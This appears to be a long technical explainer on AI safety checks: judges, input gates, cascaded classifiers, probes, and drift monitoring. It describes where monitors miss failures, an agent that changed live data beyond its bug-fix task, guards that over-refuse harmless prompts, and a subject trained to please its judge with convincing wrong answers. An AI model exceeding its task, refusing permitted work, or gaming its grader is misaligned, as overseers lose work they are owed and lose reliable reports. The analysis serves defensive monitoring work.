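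The reference ratings came from several language models that were given the failure each session contained. Apollo Research refined this process until the ratings matched the researchers' own views in 99 of 100 cases. Still, the test measures agreement with other models rather than actual harm.

Of the single models, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at a cost of $0.42 per session. Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning reached 0.89 for $0.19, and its ratings were off by about one point on average. Averaging Opus with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation only to 0.92 and cost $0.89 per session. Nearly every model rated unwanted deletions more accurately than other failures, and most rated ignored instructions least accurately.

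A good ranking is enough if people review the 50 worst sessions each day, but not if every rating of 7 or more triggers an alarm, because models use the scale differently. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference rating was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and Opus 5. In another, an agent saved an access token that was public by design. The reference rating was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and Opus 3. An alarm set at 7 would have flagged both sessions with GPT-5.5 as the judge and neither with Opus. An operator should therefore set the threshold separately for each judge and check it again after changing models.

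OpenAI monitors its own coding agents in a similar way. According to IT Brief Australia, its internal monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' actions and reasoning. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and severity, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. If an agent deleted a customer record, staff could then restore it from a backup, but the monitor could not have prevented the deletion. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

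OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it has extended misalignment monitoring to all tool use in the model's external deployment, with a system that parallels the internal one. Astra's system card reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the wider coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor catches a larger share of failures.

OpenAI describes the compute cost only as "significant", but Apollo Research's prices give a rough idea of what another operator might pay. Gemini 3 Flash, the low-cost judge Apollo recommends, costs $0.04 per session, so grading a million sessions would cost about $40,000, compared with $420,000 for Opus 4.8.

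## Combining an early check with a late one

OpenAI's coding agent already combines two checks, because the sandbox determines which actions the reviewing agent reads. An operator with a gate on the input and a judge on the output can have both check everything, with either able to block, or can similarly use the gate's score to choose which outputs the judge reads. A *cascade* is any series of checks in which one that uses fewer resources determines which cases go to one that uses more. The two checks can also be at the same point and read the same text.

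### What a second check adds

Suppose a gate catches 60% of failures and a judge catches 80%. If their misses are independent, the judge catches 80% of the 40% that the gate missed, and together they catch 60 + 32 = 92%. If the judge catches only half of what the gate missed, the total is 60 + 20 = 80%, the same as the judge alone. In that case, the judge would catch every failure the gate catches, so the gate adds no recall, though it may still save money by stopping runs before they start.

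Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If one check misses 40% of failures and the other misses 20%, both miss the same failure 8% of the time when ρ is 0 and 20% of the time when ρ is 0.61. The correlation can't be higher than 0.61 with these miss rates, so a correlation that looks moderate can mean that the weaker check adds nothing.

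All this assumes that a flag from either check is enough to block. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this rule *screening*, and calls the rule that both checks must flag a case *confirmation*. The table compares the two rules for the same gate and judge, assuming that 3.6% of cases are failures and that each check independently flags 5% of successes.

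| Rule | Cases the judge reads | Recall if misses are independent | Recall if the judge catches half of the gate's misses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening (either flag blocks) | 93%, those the gate passed | 92% | 80% | 9.75% |
| Confirmation (both must flag) | 7%, those the gate flagged | 48% | 60% | 0.25% |

Overlap between the checks lowers recall under screening and raises it under confirmation. An operator has to take the recall and the amount of judging from the same row. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* describes an earlier implementation that combined the amount of judging from confirmation with the decisions from screening. Doing that here would mean promising 92% recall for 7% of the judging.

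### How often two checks miss the same case

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a guard should block, and measured how often different checks missed the same action. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% (seven actions) did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% (29 actions) got through.

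A check's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how much it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Even when a check's errors are independent of a judge's, its miss rate limits how much it adds. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud and network infrastructure, the original rules missed 53%, so they let through about half of what a judge missed.

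The counts also depend on whether the operator treats a referral to human review as a catch. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower rate is valid only if someone reviews the referred actions.

All of Yang's checks read the same proposed action. An assessor and a judge read different text, so their misses may be less alike, though an ordinary-looking question with a plausible wrong answer could still get past both. To measure how often they miss the same failures, an operator can have both score every test case without blocking any, but this requires many known failures. With 100, an assessor that catches 60% leaves only 40 for measuring the judge's recall on the assessor's misses, and that estimate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

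False alarms also have to be measured on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and gave it 100 harmless prompts. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it generates its answer, so the others worked on different material than in the separate tests. A gate and a judge that only read text should not interact this way, but an operator who also adds a cautionary system prompt might see a similar effect.

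### Judging only the risky outputs

Selective judging can be better than either check alone, as the earlier example of 1,000 requests shows. In that example, an ideal assessor picked out 100 risky requests that included 30 of the 39 expected failures, and the better judge had 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Suppose the judge reads only the outputs for those 100 requests, with the same error rates.

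| Design | Outputs judged | Failures stopped | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the risky requests | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Judge every output | 1,000 | 35 | 19 |
| Judge the risky outputs | 100 | 27 | 1 |

Judging the other 900 outputs as well would stop about eight more failures but lose 18 more correct answers. So if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a correct one does good, selective judging always beats judging everything. If judging an output costs 0.3 times as much as a run, selective judging also beats rejecting the risky requests once a correct answer is worth more than the cost of about two runs. This makes selective judging worthwhile across most of the range of answer values where neither check was worth using alone.

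If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, selective judging is never the best of the three designs, and the choice is again between the other two. A real assessor would also leave more than nine expected failures in the low-risk group, where no judge would check them.

### The Jev study

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, answers a developer's question with a probability. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used it both before and after running Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 970 prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 harmless. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous.

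In the simple design, Jev scores each prompt and the system blocks those at 0.5 or above. In the tiered design, the system blocks prompts at 0.9 or above and lets the subject answer those below 0.3 without review. For scores in between, the subject writes an answer, Jev scores it, and the system withholds it if that score is 0.5 or above. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored an answer for every prompt and Jev's scores for everything that might need review, so they could also work out what the tiered design would have done without the review.

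| Design | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Outputs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Input gate | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Tiered, with output review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Tiered, review switched off | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0 |

The tiered design refused far fewer harmless prompts than the input gate because it raised the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding the review then stopped seven more answers to harmful-labelled prompts and six more answers to harmless ones.

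Jev reviewed 79 outputs and blocked 13. A co-author read the 13 and judged six harmless. Jev blocked 19% of the reviewed answers to prompts labelled harmful (7 of 36) and 14% of those to harmless prompts (6 of 43), so it barely distinguished the two groups. One likely reason is that Jev received the answer without the prompt. For instance, it blocked an answer about choking an opponent in judo that might look more acceptable next to the question.

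Tuning the thresholds matters about as much as adding the second stage. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the input gate alone refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered design, and answered 4.6% of harmful-labelled ones, compared with 5.6% for the tiered design. Retuning the tiered design reduced that 5.6% to 3.9%, with 3.0% of outputs reviewed. But Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose these thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure the results. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two designs did equally well, and the best tiered design used no review. Both refused 14% of harmless prompts, although the limit during tuning had been 10%.

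The study counts a prompt as answered if the response matches nothing on a list of refusal phrases. In a sample of 40 unfiltered answers to harmful-labelled prompts, six were safe. The gate is also a prompt guard, which suits a small subject that answers nearly three-quarters of harmful-labelled prompts. The seven models in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues responded harmlessly to most malicious-labelled prompts, so a judge that reads the output could keep many more good answers from being blocked there. An assessor trained on the subject's own records might also choose better cases for review, but the study doesn't test one.

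### A cheap screen before a costly check

When false alarms are the main problem, having a second model recheck flagged documents can work better than setting a stricter threshold. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 screened legal contracts for planted instructions, and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 reread the ones Haiku flagged. This removed every false positive in the test and kept recall at 90.0%. It cost 0.02 cents more per document than Haiku alone. Using Opus for every contract would have cost 6.5 times as much as the combination. Using Haiku alone and acting only on flags with at least 95% confidence avoided the extra 0.02 cents, but recall fell to 84.4% and 0.53% of harmless documents were still flagged.

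The second check can't catch failures that the screen doesn't forward. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), Jev alone flagged 99% of one kind of web attack that was missing from the training data. The researchers then added a cheaper model as a screen, which forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev. The cascade caught 19% of those attacks when the screen was a simple model based on short sequences of text, and 79% when it was ModernBERT, a small language model. A set of rules built without any attack data was a better screen for this kind of attack, at 97%, but the cascade with those rules caught only 29% of another kind. The screen therefore needs its own recall test, on kinds of failure that weren't used to build it.

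### From two classifiers to one exchange classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on the input to Anthropic's Claude models and another on the output. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The output classifier scores the response at every token and can stop it partway. Together the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

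An output classifier that can't see the request has the same problem as Jev's reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which assesses the prompt and then reads the response in the context of that prompt as the model writes. Running a larger model over every response increased the compute needed for the checks by 50%, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little compute and later replaced that stage with a linear probe.

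| System | Compute for the checks (original = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and sends it about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's compute per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Cutting the small classifier's compute by a given percentage thus saves more than cutting the traffic sent to the second stage by the same percentage. The total in the table fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for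 the cascade.

The first stage takes little compute because it uses a probe. By the paper's estimate, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system averages the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Averaging helps because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, which fits Yang's finding that different kinds of check have fewer misses in common.

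A flag from the first stage leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage. With 5.5% of all traffic escalated and 0.05% of all traffic refused, the second stage clears more than 99% of what it receives.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third if measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for their own version of the old design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is close to the 0.8% obtained by taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead.

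### Gemini's two thresholds

Google's cascade for Gemini resembles the tiered Jev design, except that both stages read only the input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, the rule is:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the request as harmless;
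- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the request as harmful;
- if it is in between, ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model.

Anthropic's system refuses an exchange only after the classifier has also checked it. Google's can flag a request on the probe's score alone if the score is high enough. This saves a call to the later check in the clearest cases, but a confident mistake by the probe goes uncorrected. Kramár and colleagues try many pairs of thresholds on validation data and keep those with the best trade-off between compute and error. Their error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

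Deferring about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Deferring 8% of requests of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every request to Flash, so the figure of a fiftieth probably applies to a setting that defers fewer or shorter requests.

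In a review of industry practice, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes OpenAI's two-stage check on GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier picks out conversations on a sensitive topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. A topic is easier to recognise than harm, but filtering by topic sends every harmless question on the subject to the reasoning model, which takes more compute.

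### Choosing a model before and after the answer

For wrong answers, an alarm is more useful if a better model can take over. In a common design, a cheap model answers every question, a check reads the answer, and an expensive model redoes the ones that look wrong. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) works out when this costs less than sending everything to the expensive model. Let κ be the cheap model's cost as a share of the expensive model's, and e the share of questions that go on to the expensive model. The design saves money only if

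e < 1 − κ.

Suppose the cheap model is right 80% of the time, and the check flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. The check then flags 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 of all answers, so e is 0.24. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the expensive one, the total is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 of the expensive model's cost. If it costs four-fifths as much, the total is 1.04, and the operator would do better to use only the expensive model. The formula leaves out the cost of the check, so the cost of a separate judge must be added.

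An assessor can avoid some of the wasted runs by sending hard questions straight to the expensive model. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, combine the two ideas. *Routing* picks a model from the question alone, which needs an assessor's estimate. *Cascading* runs models in a fixed order and decides after each answer whether to continue, which needs a judge's estimate. Their *cascade routing* can start with any model and reconsiders after every answer. At each step it looks for the set of models with the highest value of

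expected quality − λ × cost,

where λ is the value the operator places on saving money.

Suppose the assessor estimates that a cheap model with a cost of 0.5 has a 50% chance of being right, and that an expensive model with a cost of 1 has an 80% chance. With λ at 0.1, their scores (probability minus λ times cost) are 0.45 and 0.70, so the question goes straight to the expensive model. With λ at 0.7, the scores are 0.15 and 0.10, so the cheap model goes first. If the judge then estimates that the cheap model's answer has only a 5% chance of being right, running the expensive model would add about 0.75 to the expected quality, slightly more than its weighted cost of 0.7, so it is worth running. If the judge's estimate is 40%, the gain would be only about 0.40, so it is not.

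The results show when each estimate matters. Each score is the area under the curve of quality against cost, as a percentage. The baseline does not use the individual question.

| Test | Baseline | Routing | Cascading | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues, ten models, near-perfect judge | 40.5 | 40.5 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Mathematics and coding, good assessor | 45.2 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
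| Reasoning questions, Llama models, weak estimates | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

On the software issues, the judge ran the benchmark's own tests, which an operator with a new issue wouldn't have. In the mathematics and coding test, the assessor had information about which benchmark each question came from and could send the question to the model trained for that subject. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that cascading is worthwhile only when the estimate made after the answer is much better than the one made before it. Otherwise it is cheaper to choose the right model at the start.

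In the first two tests, using both estimates was hardly better than using whichever one was good. The advantage of using both is that the operator doesn't have to know in advance which one will be good. When both estimates were weak, as they will be for many operators, cascade routing beat the better of the two simpler methods by at most about a point.

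## Keeping the checks working

A check's error rate can change after it is measured. The provider may replace the model being checked, users may ask new kinds of questions, and the model's answers may change in style. Storing the model's version, the check's score and any later outcome with every request makes it much easier to tell which of these has happened.

### When the subject changes

Providers retire old models, so an operator may have to switch versions. The assessor then still predicts the old model's failures, and its predictions drift away from the outcomes in the logs. If it gives accepted requests an average failure risk of 4%, but people find 12 failures in a random sample of 100 of them, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

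Average accuracy can stay the same when a model update changes which questions the model gets right. Suppose the old and new versions each get 80 of 100 fixed test questions right, but ten of the new version's correct answers are on questions the old version missed. Ten others must then have gone from right to wrong, so the old records are wrong for 20 questions. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance alone.

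A few spot checks can't show that a prompt is reliable. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each run as a coin flip with an unknown chance of success. They found that ordinary programs tend to work on every case or on none, so a few passing tests are strong evidence. Prompts run on a language model often work on most cases but not all, and a few passes can't distinguish these prompts from reliable ones. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, five passes in five tests leave only a 26% chance that the true rate is above 95%. It would take 58 passes in a row to raise that chance to 95%.

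An operator who can't collect a full set of new records can adapt the old assessor with a small reference set, as in *100 instances is all you need*. The 2024 study tested this method on 4,285 questions answered by 30 models and on 37,529 reasoning questions answered by 14 OpenAI models. The models treated as new were deliberately unlike those in the training data. In the OpenAI collection, for example, they were all versions of GPT-4, while the assessor was trained only on GPT-3.5 and earlier generations.

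On questions similar to the training data, an assessor trained on the new model's full results was always better, but usually only slightly. Using more than about 100 reference questions brought no further gain, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. On the reasoning questions, cutting the training set from about 20,000 records to 3,000 made little difference in most tests, so a full retraining may also work with fewer records.

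The method did much worse on subjects or kinds of reasoning left out of training. In four of these seven tests, it did worse than at least one of two simpler assessors, one that ignored the new model's results and one that used only those results. Assessors trained on the new model's full results also did poorly in some of these tests, so the small reference set was not the main problem. The study suggests that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks. Another possibility is that the questions were poorly represented, because the assessors used embeddings, which capture what a question is about better than what makes it hard.

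### New kinds of input

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes each question by what it demands, using a language model to rate it on 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning and knowledge of applied science, from 0 to 5 or above. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The pharmacist's dose question might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 3 for applied science. For each of 15 subject models, a random forest trained on these numbers predicted which questions that model would get wrong.

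The study used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The table shows the AUROC of this assessor and two others, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

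On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model. They did better on new benchmarks, especially in calibration, where the average gap between predicted and observed success rates was 4 percentage points for the ratings and 12 for the fine-tuned model. Probabilities that are 12 points off would be of little use to a hospital that diverts questions above a 5% risk.

Even the ratings lost accuracy, mostly on the reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The study attributes the drop to training data that lacks many combinations of demands and has few questions hard enough for the best models. Broader data should recover most of the lost accuracy, according to the study, but it did not test this. The models being assessed today are far stronger than o1, so an operator would need harder questions than the study used.

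Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post about the study's publication in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions of how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the preprint, the AUROCs for these models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87, so the post may be calling AUROC, a measure of ranking, accuracy. If the post does mean the share of correct predictions, the figure for GPT-4o should be compared with 71%, the accuracy of always predicting success on the preprint's questions.

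Later tests fit the same pattern. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and predicted their results on another, with a mean AUROC of 0.77–0.86 depending on the pair of benchmarks. The shift was mild because every benchmark tested mathematics. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) found prediction much harder between different kinds of test than within one kind, and warns against using it instead of direct testing on representative data. *Scales++* (2025) combines the two adaptation methods by using the demand ratings to choose a small set of test questions.

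Rating a request could also take 18 or more calls to a language model, because each scale has its own instructions. Those calls might use more compute than the subject's run. In the original study, the six most informative scales predicted almost as well as the full set, which makes the method more practical.

A new kind of input shows up in the logs as a growing share of requests unlike any in the evaluation records, or as errors concentrated in one topic. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, questions about chemotherapy will arrive before any records of them exist. The system can send these questions to a judge or a person until it has enough labels to test the assessor on them. A replacement assessor that did well elsewhere would need the same test, because the best assessors in *PredictaBoard* were not the best on its unfamiliar problems.

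### When a tendency shifts

Ability scales assume that more is better, but a model can be too cautious as well as too bold. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance of success on a task as

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of a tendency, *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and *a* sets how quickly success falls off outside those limits. The constant A makes the highest value 1. If *u* is infinite, too much of the tendency never hurts and the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

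Suppose an update makes the hospital's assistant more cautious without changing what it knows. It may stop guessing about rare drugs and start refusing ordinary dose questions. An assessor built only on ability would miss both changes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond what they know. Estimates of these tendencies from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities predicted it better than either alone. They used easy questions so that ability would matter little, which probably made the tendencies more visible than they would be in ordinary use. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 28 rubrics for measuring such tendencies.

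### Wording mistaken for risk

A check can learn to associate certain words with failure and then flag them wherever they occur. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often guards flagged harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. The guard model Granite flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word (1.8%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.6%). The study's own guard flagged none.

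XSTest is the usual test of how systems handle harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. In July 2026, Li and Zhan used it in *Safe Responses Matter* to study multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They generated an image to match each prompt and measured how often guards led to a refusal.

| Guard | With LLaVA 1.6 | With Qwen 3.5 |
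|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 74% | 100% |
| QGuard | 100% | 100% |
| LoD | 88% | 100% |
| LoD, retrained | 71% | 100% |
| ProGuard | 78% | 78% |
| OutGuard (Li and Zhan's own) | 58% | 63% |

Li and Zhan argue that guards over-refuse because they judge the input's risk and ignore how the model would respond. To support this, they retrained LoD on OutGuard's training data, which labels whether the model's response was harmful. On test data similar to the training data, LoD's over-refusal with LLaVA fell from 63% to 11%, but the share of harmful responses it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from predicting whether the response would be harmful, which an assessor can also do. OutGuard itself is not an assessor, because it reads the subject's activations while the subject writes.

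The XSTest results are weaker evidence against checking inputs. QGuard had an AUROC of 0.5 and refused everything, so its scores or its threshold were useless in this setup. Li and Zhan's table also lists ProGuard as a check on finished outputs. Other guards do far better on the text alone. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest. The generated images may have made harmless prompts look more harmful.

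Ordinary traffic contains fewer alarming words. Versions of the guard in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7–5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic and 2.3–2.8% of harmless responses. The false-alarm rate was again lower for responses, but only by a few percentage points.

An operator can look for words that are much more common in flagged requests than in the rest, then rewrite some of those requests in neutral language. "What is the lethal dose?" and "Above what dose does this drug become life-threatening?" should get similar scores. If they don't, the operator should run the subject on both versions before concluding that the assessor is wrong, because rewording can change the real risk. Angell and colleagues found this for harmful requests.

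### The errors that early rejection hides

When an assessor rejects a request before the run, there is no answer for a person to check later, whereas an answer that a judge wrongly blocks stays in the log. An overcautious assessor can therefore look excellent, because the few requests it accepts go well and nobody sees how the others would have gone. Retraining the assessor on the logs makes this worse, since they contain outcomes only for accepted requests. If an update teaches the subject to handle a topic that the assessor rejects, the logs will contain no evidence of the improvement.

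The remedy is to run a random sample of the rejected inputs anyway. Suppose the hospital's assessor rejects 2,000 inputs a day. The system picks 100 at random and runs the subject on them, and only reviewers see the answers. If 20 of the answers are right, about 20% of the rejections were mistaken. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. That means somewhere between 240 and 560 mistaken rejections a day. Alotaibi and Ahmed use a slightly different formula for samples of this size, the Wilson interval, which gives 13–29% here. After a week of such samples the margin shrinks to 3 points, provided nothing changed in the meantime.

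A success in the sample doesn't prove that rejecting the input was a bad decision. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as sending the question to a person, the hospital should reject questions with a 6% risk of failure, even though the subject would get 94% of them right. The operator should therefore compare the number of successes with the assessor's predictions for the same 100 inputs. If there are 20 successes and the assessor predicted an average success rate of 18%, its predictions were about right. If it predicted 4%, it is far too pessimistic and needs recalibrating.

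The operator can also use the sample to correct the assessor's training data. Each of the 100 inputs represents 20 rejected ones, so it should get 20 times the weight of an accepted input in retraining, assuming that every accepted input has a label. At one minute per label, labeling 100 inputs a day takes an hour and 40 minutes, so a small operator may prefer 100 a week. For an agent, a safe setting means a copy of the database and no way to send email or reach other live systems.

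### Judges and newer subjects

A judge sees the new subject's answers but may still grade them badly. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On the study's olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models were right 17–26% of the time and the newer ones 42–50%. The judge compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, shown in both orders, and had to pick the right one each time.

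All nine combinations of three judges and three training methods did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The next table shows the gains on those answers for the method that trains a judge on pairs of good and bad verdicts.

| Judge | Change from older to newer answers | Gain from retraining from scratch | Gain from further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
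| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |

The first column mixes two effects, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot even for a judge trained on its answers. The gains compare judges on the same answers, so they measure the effect of newer training data. That effect depends on the training method. When Llama was trained only to imitate good verdicts, retraining gained 0.3 points, compared with a loss of 4.1 points. On the older models' answers, retrained judges scored within about three points of the old judges, so an operator can use one retrained judge for both versions during a changeover.

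New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Some of this gap may exist because judges memorized answers to questions they had seen. Whatever the cause, testing a judge on familiar questions will overstate how well it works in use.

Singh and colleagues tested small judges that compare two answers, so the exact losses may not carry over to a large prompted model that grades one answer at a time. A prompted judge needs no training data, but its instructions can become outdated. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly tested automatically written grading criteria on models no stronger than the one that wrote them.

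The flag rate alone can't show whether the judge has started missing a larger share of the subject's errors. Suppose the old subject got 40% of answers wrong, and the judge caught 68% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones, so it flagged 30% of all answers. After an upgrade to the subject, the judge flags 6.2%. The subject may now be wrong only 1.9% of the time, with the judge as good as before. Or the subject may be wrong 10% of the time while the judge's recall has fallen to 17%, the figure that Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured on a stronger model's mathematics. Labelling 100 of the passed answers would distinguish the two cases, because it should reveal about nine errors in the second and probably none or one in the first.

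### Training a subject to please the judge

Developers also use judges to train subjects. If training rewards whatever passes, wrong answers that the judge passes earn the same reward as correct ones. In a simple form of this training, the subject generates answers, the judge selects those that pass, and the subject learns to reproduce them. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its chance of passing, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

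This example uses invented figures to show how the problem develops. Suppose half of the subject's answers are correct and pass 90% of the time, 45% are plainly wrong and pass 10% of the time, and 5% are wrong but convincing and pass 95% of the time.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 90% |
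| 20 | 77% | 23% | 91% |
| 43 | 49% | 51% | 93% |

At first, training against the judge improves accuracy by removing plainly wrong answers. After that, the small advantage that convincing wrong answers have with the judge adds up, and accuracy returns to where it began. The pass rate never falls, so anyone who watches only the judge will see what looks like steady improvement. Fresh human labels after every few rounds would show when to stop. A second judge not used in training can also help, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

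Real judges have such preferences. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompted judges favoured certain styles, longer answers and answers in a particular position. Fine-tuned judges were more robust to these effects. Some judges also rate their own output more highly. To measure how easily style sways a judge, an operator can take wrong answers that the judge rejected, have a model make them longer and more confident without changing their content, and count how many the judge now accepts.

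### Can an output sway an assessor?

Pacchiardi and colleagues defend assessors by arguing that an output can't sway a model that never reads it. This is true when the assessor makes its prediction, but the protection is weaker in a conversation, because the input to the second question may include the subject model's first answer.

The training labels are a bigger problem. Suppose the hospital's assistant gets 30% of dose questions and 40% of drug-interaction questions wrong. The judge that labels the records catches 90% of the wrong doses but only 40% of the wrong interaction answers, which read well and contain no number to check. It never flags a correct answer. The recorded failure rates are then 27% for doses and 16% for interactions. An assessor that learns these rates perfectly will wrongly rate the interaction questions as safer, even though it never reads the answers the judge mislabeled.

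Persuasive answers can influence an assessor through the judge whose grades it is trained on, but only once the assessor is retrained. The forecasts in the study by Ashley and colleagues are exposed to this because their target was a judge's grade. The assessors in the demand-rating study are exposed too, because that study also used automated grading, which it says limits how accurate they can appear.

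Labels from an answer key or unit tests avoid this problem. If only a judge can label the records, the operator can have people relabel a sample from each topic and compare the judge's recall across topics.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Check | Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Predicted and observed failure rates part ways from one date onwards | The provider updated the subject | Run fixed reference questions on both versions |
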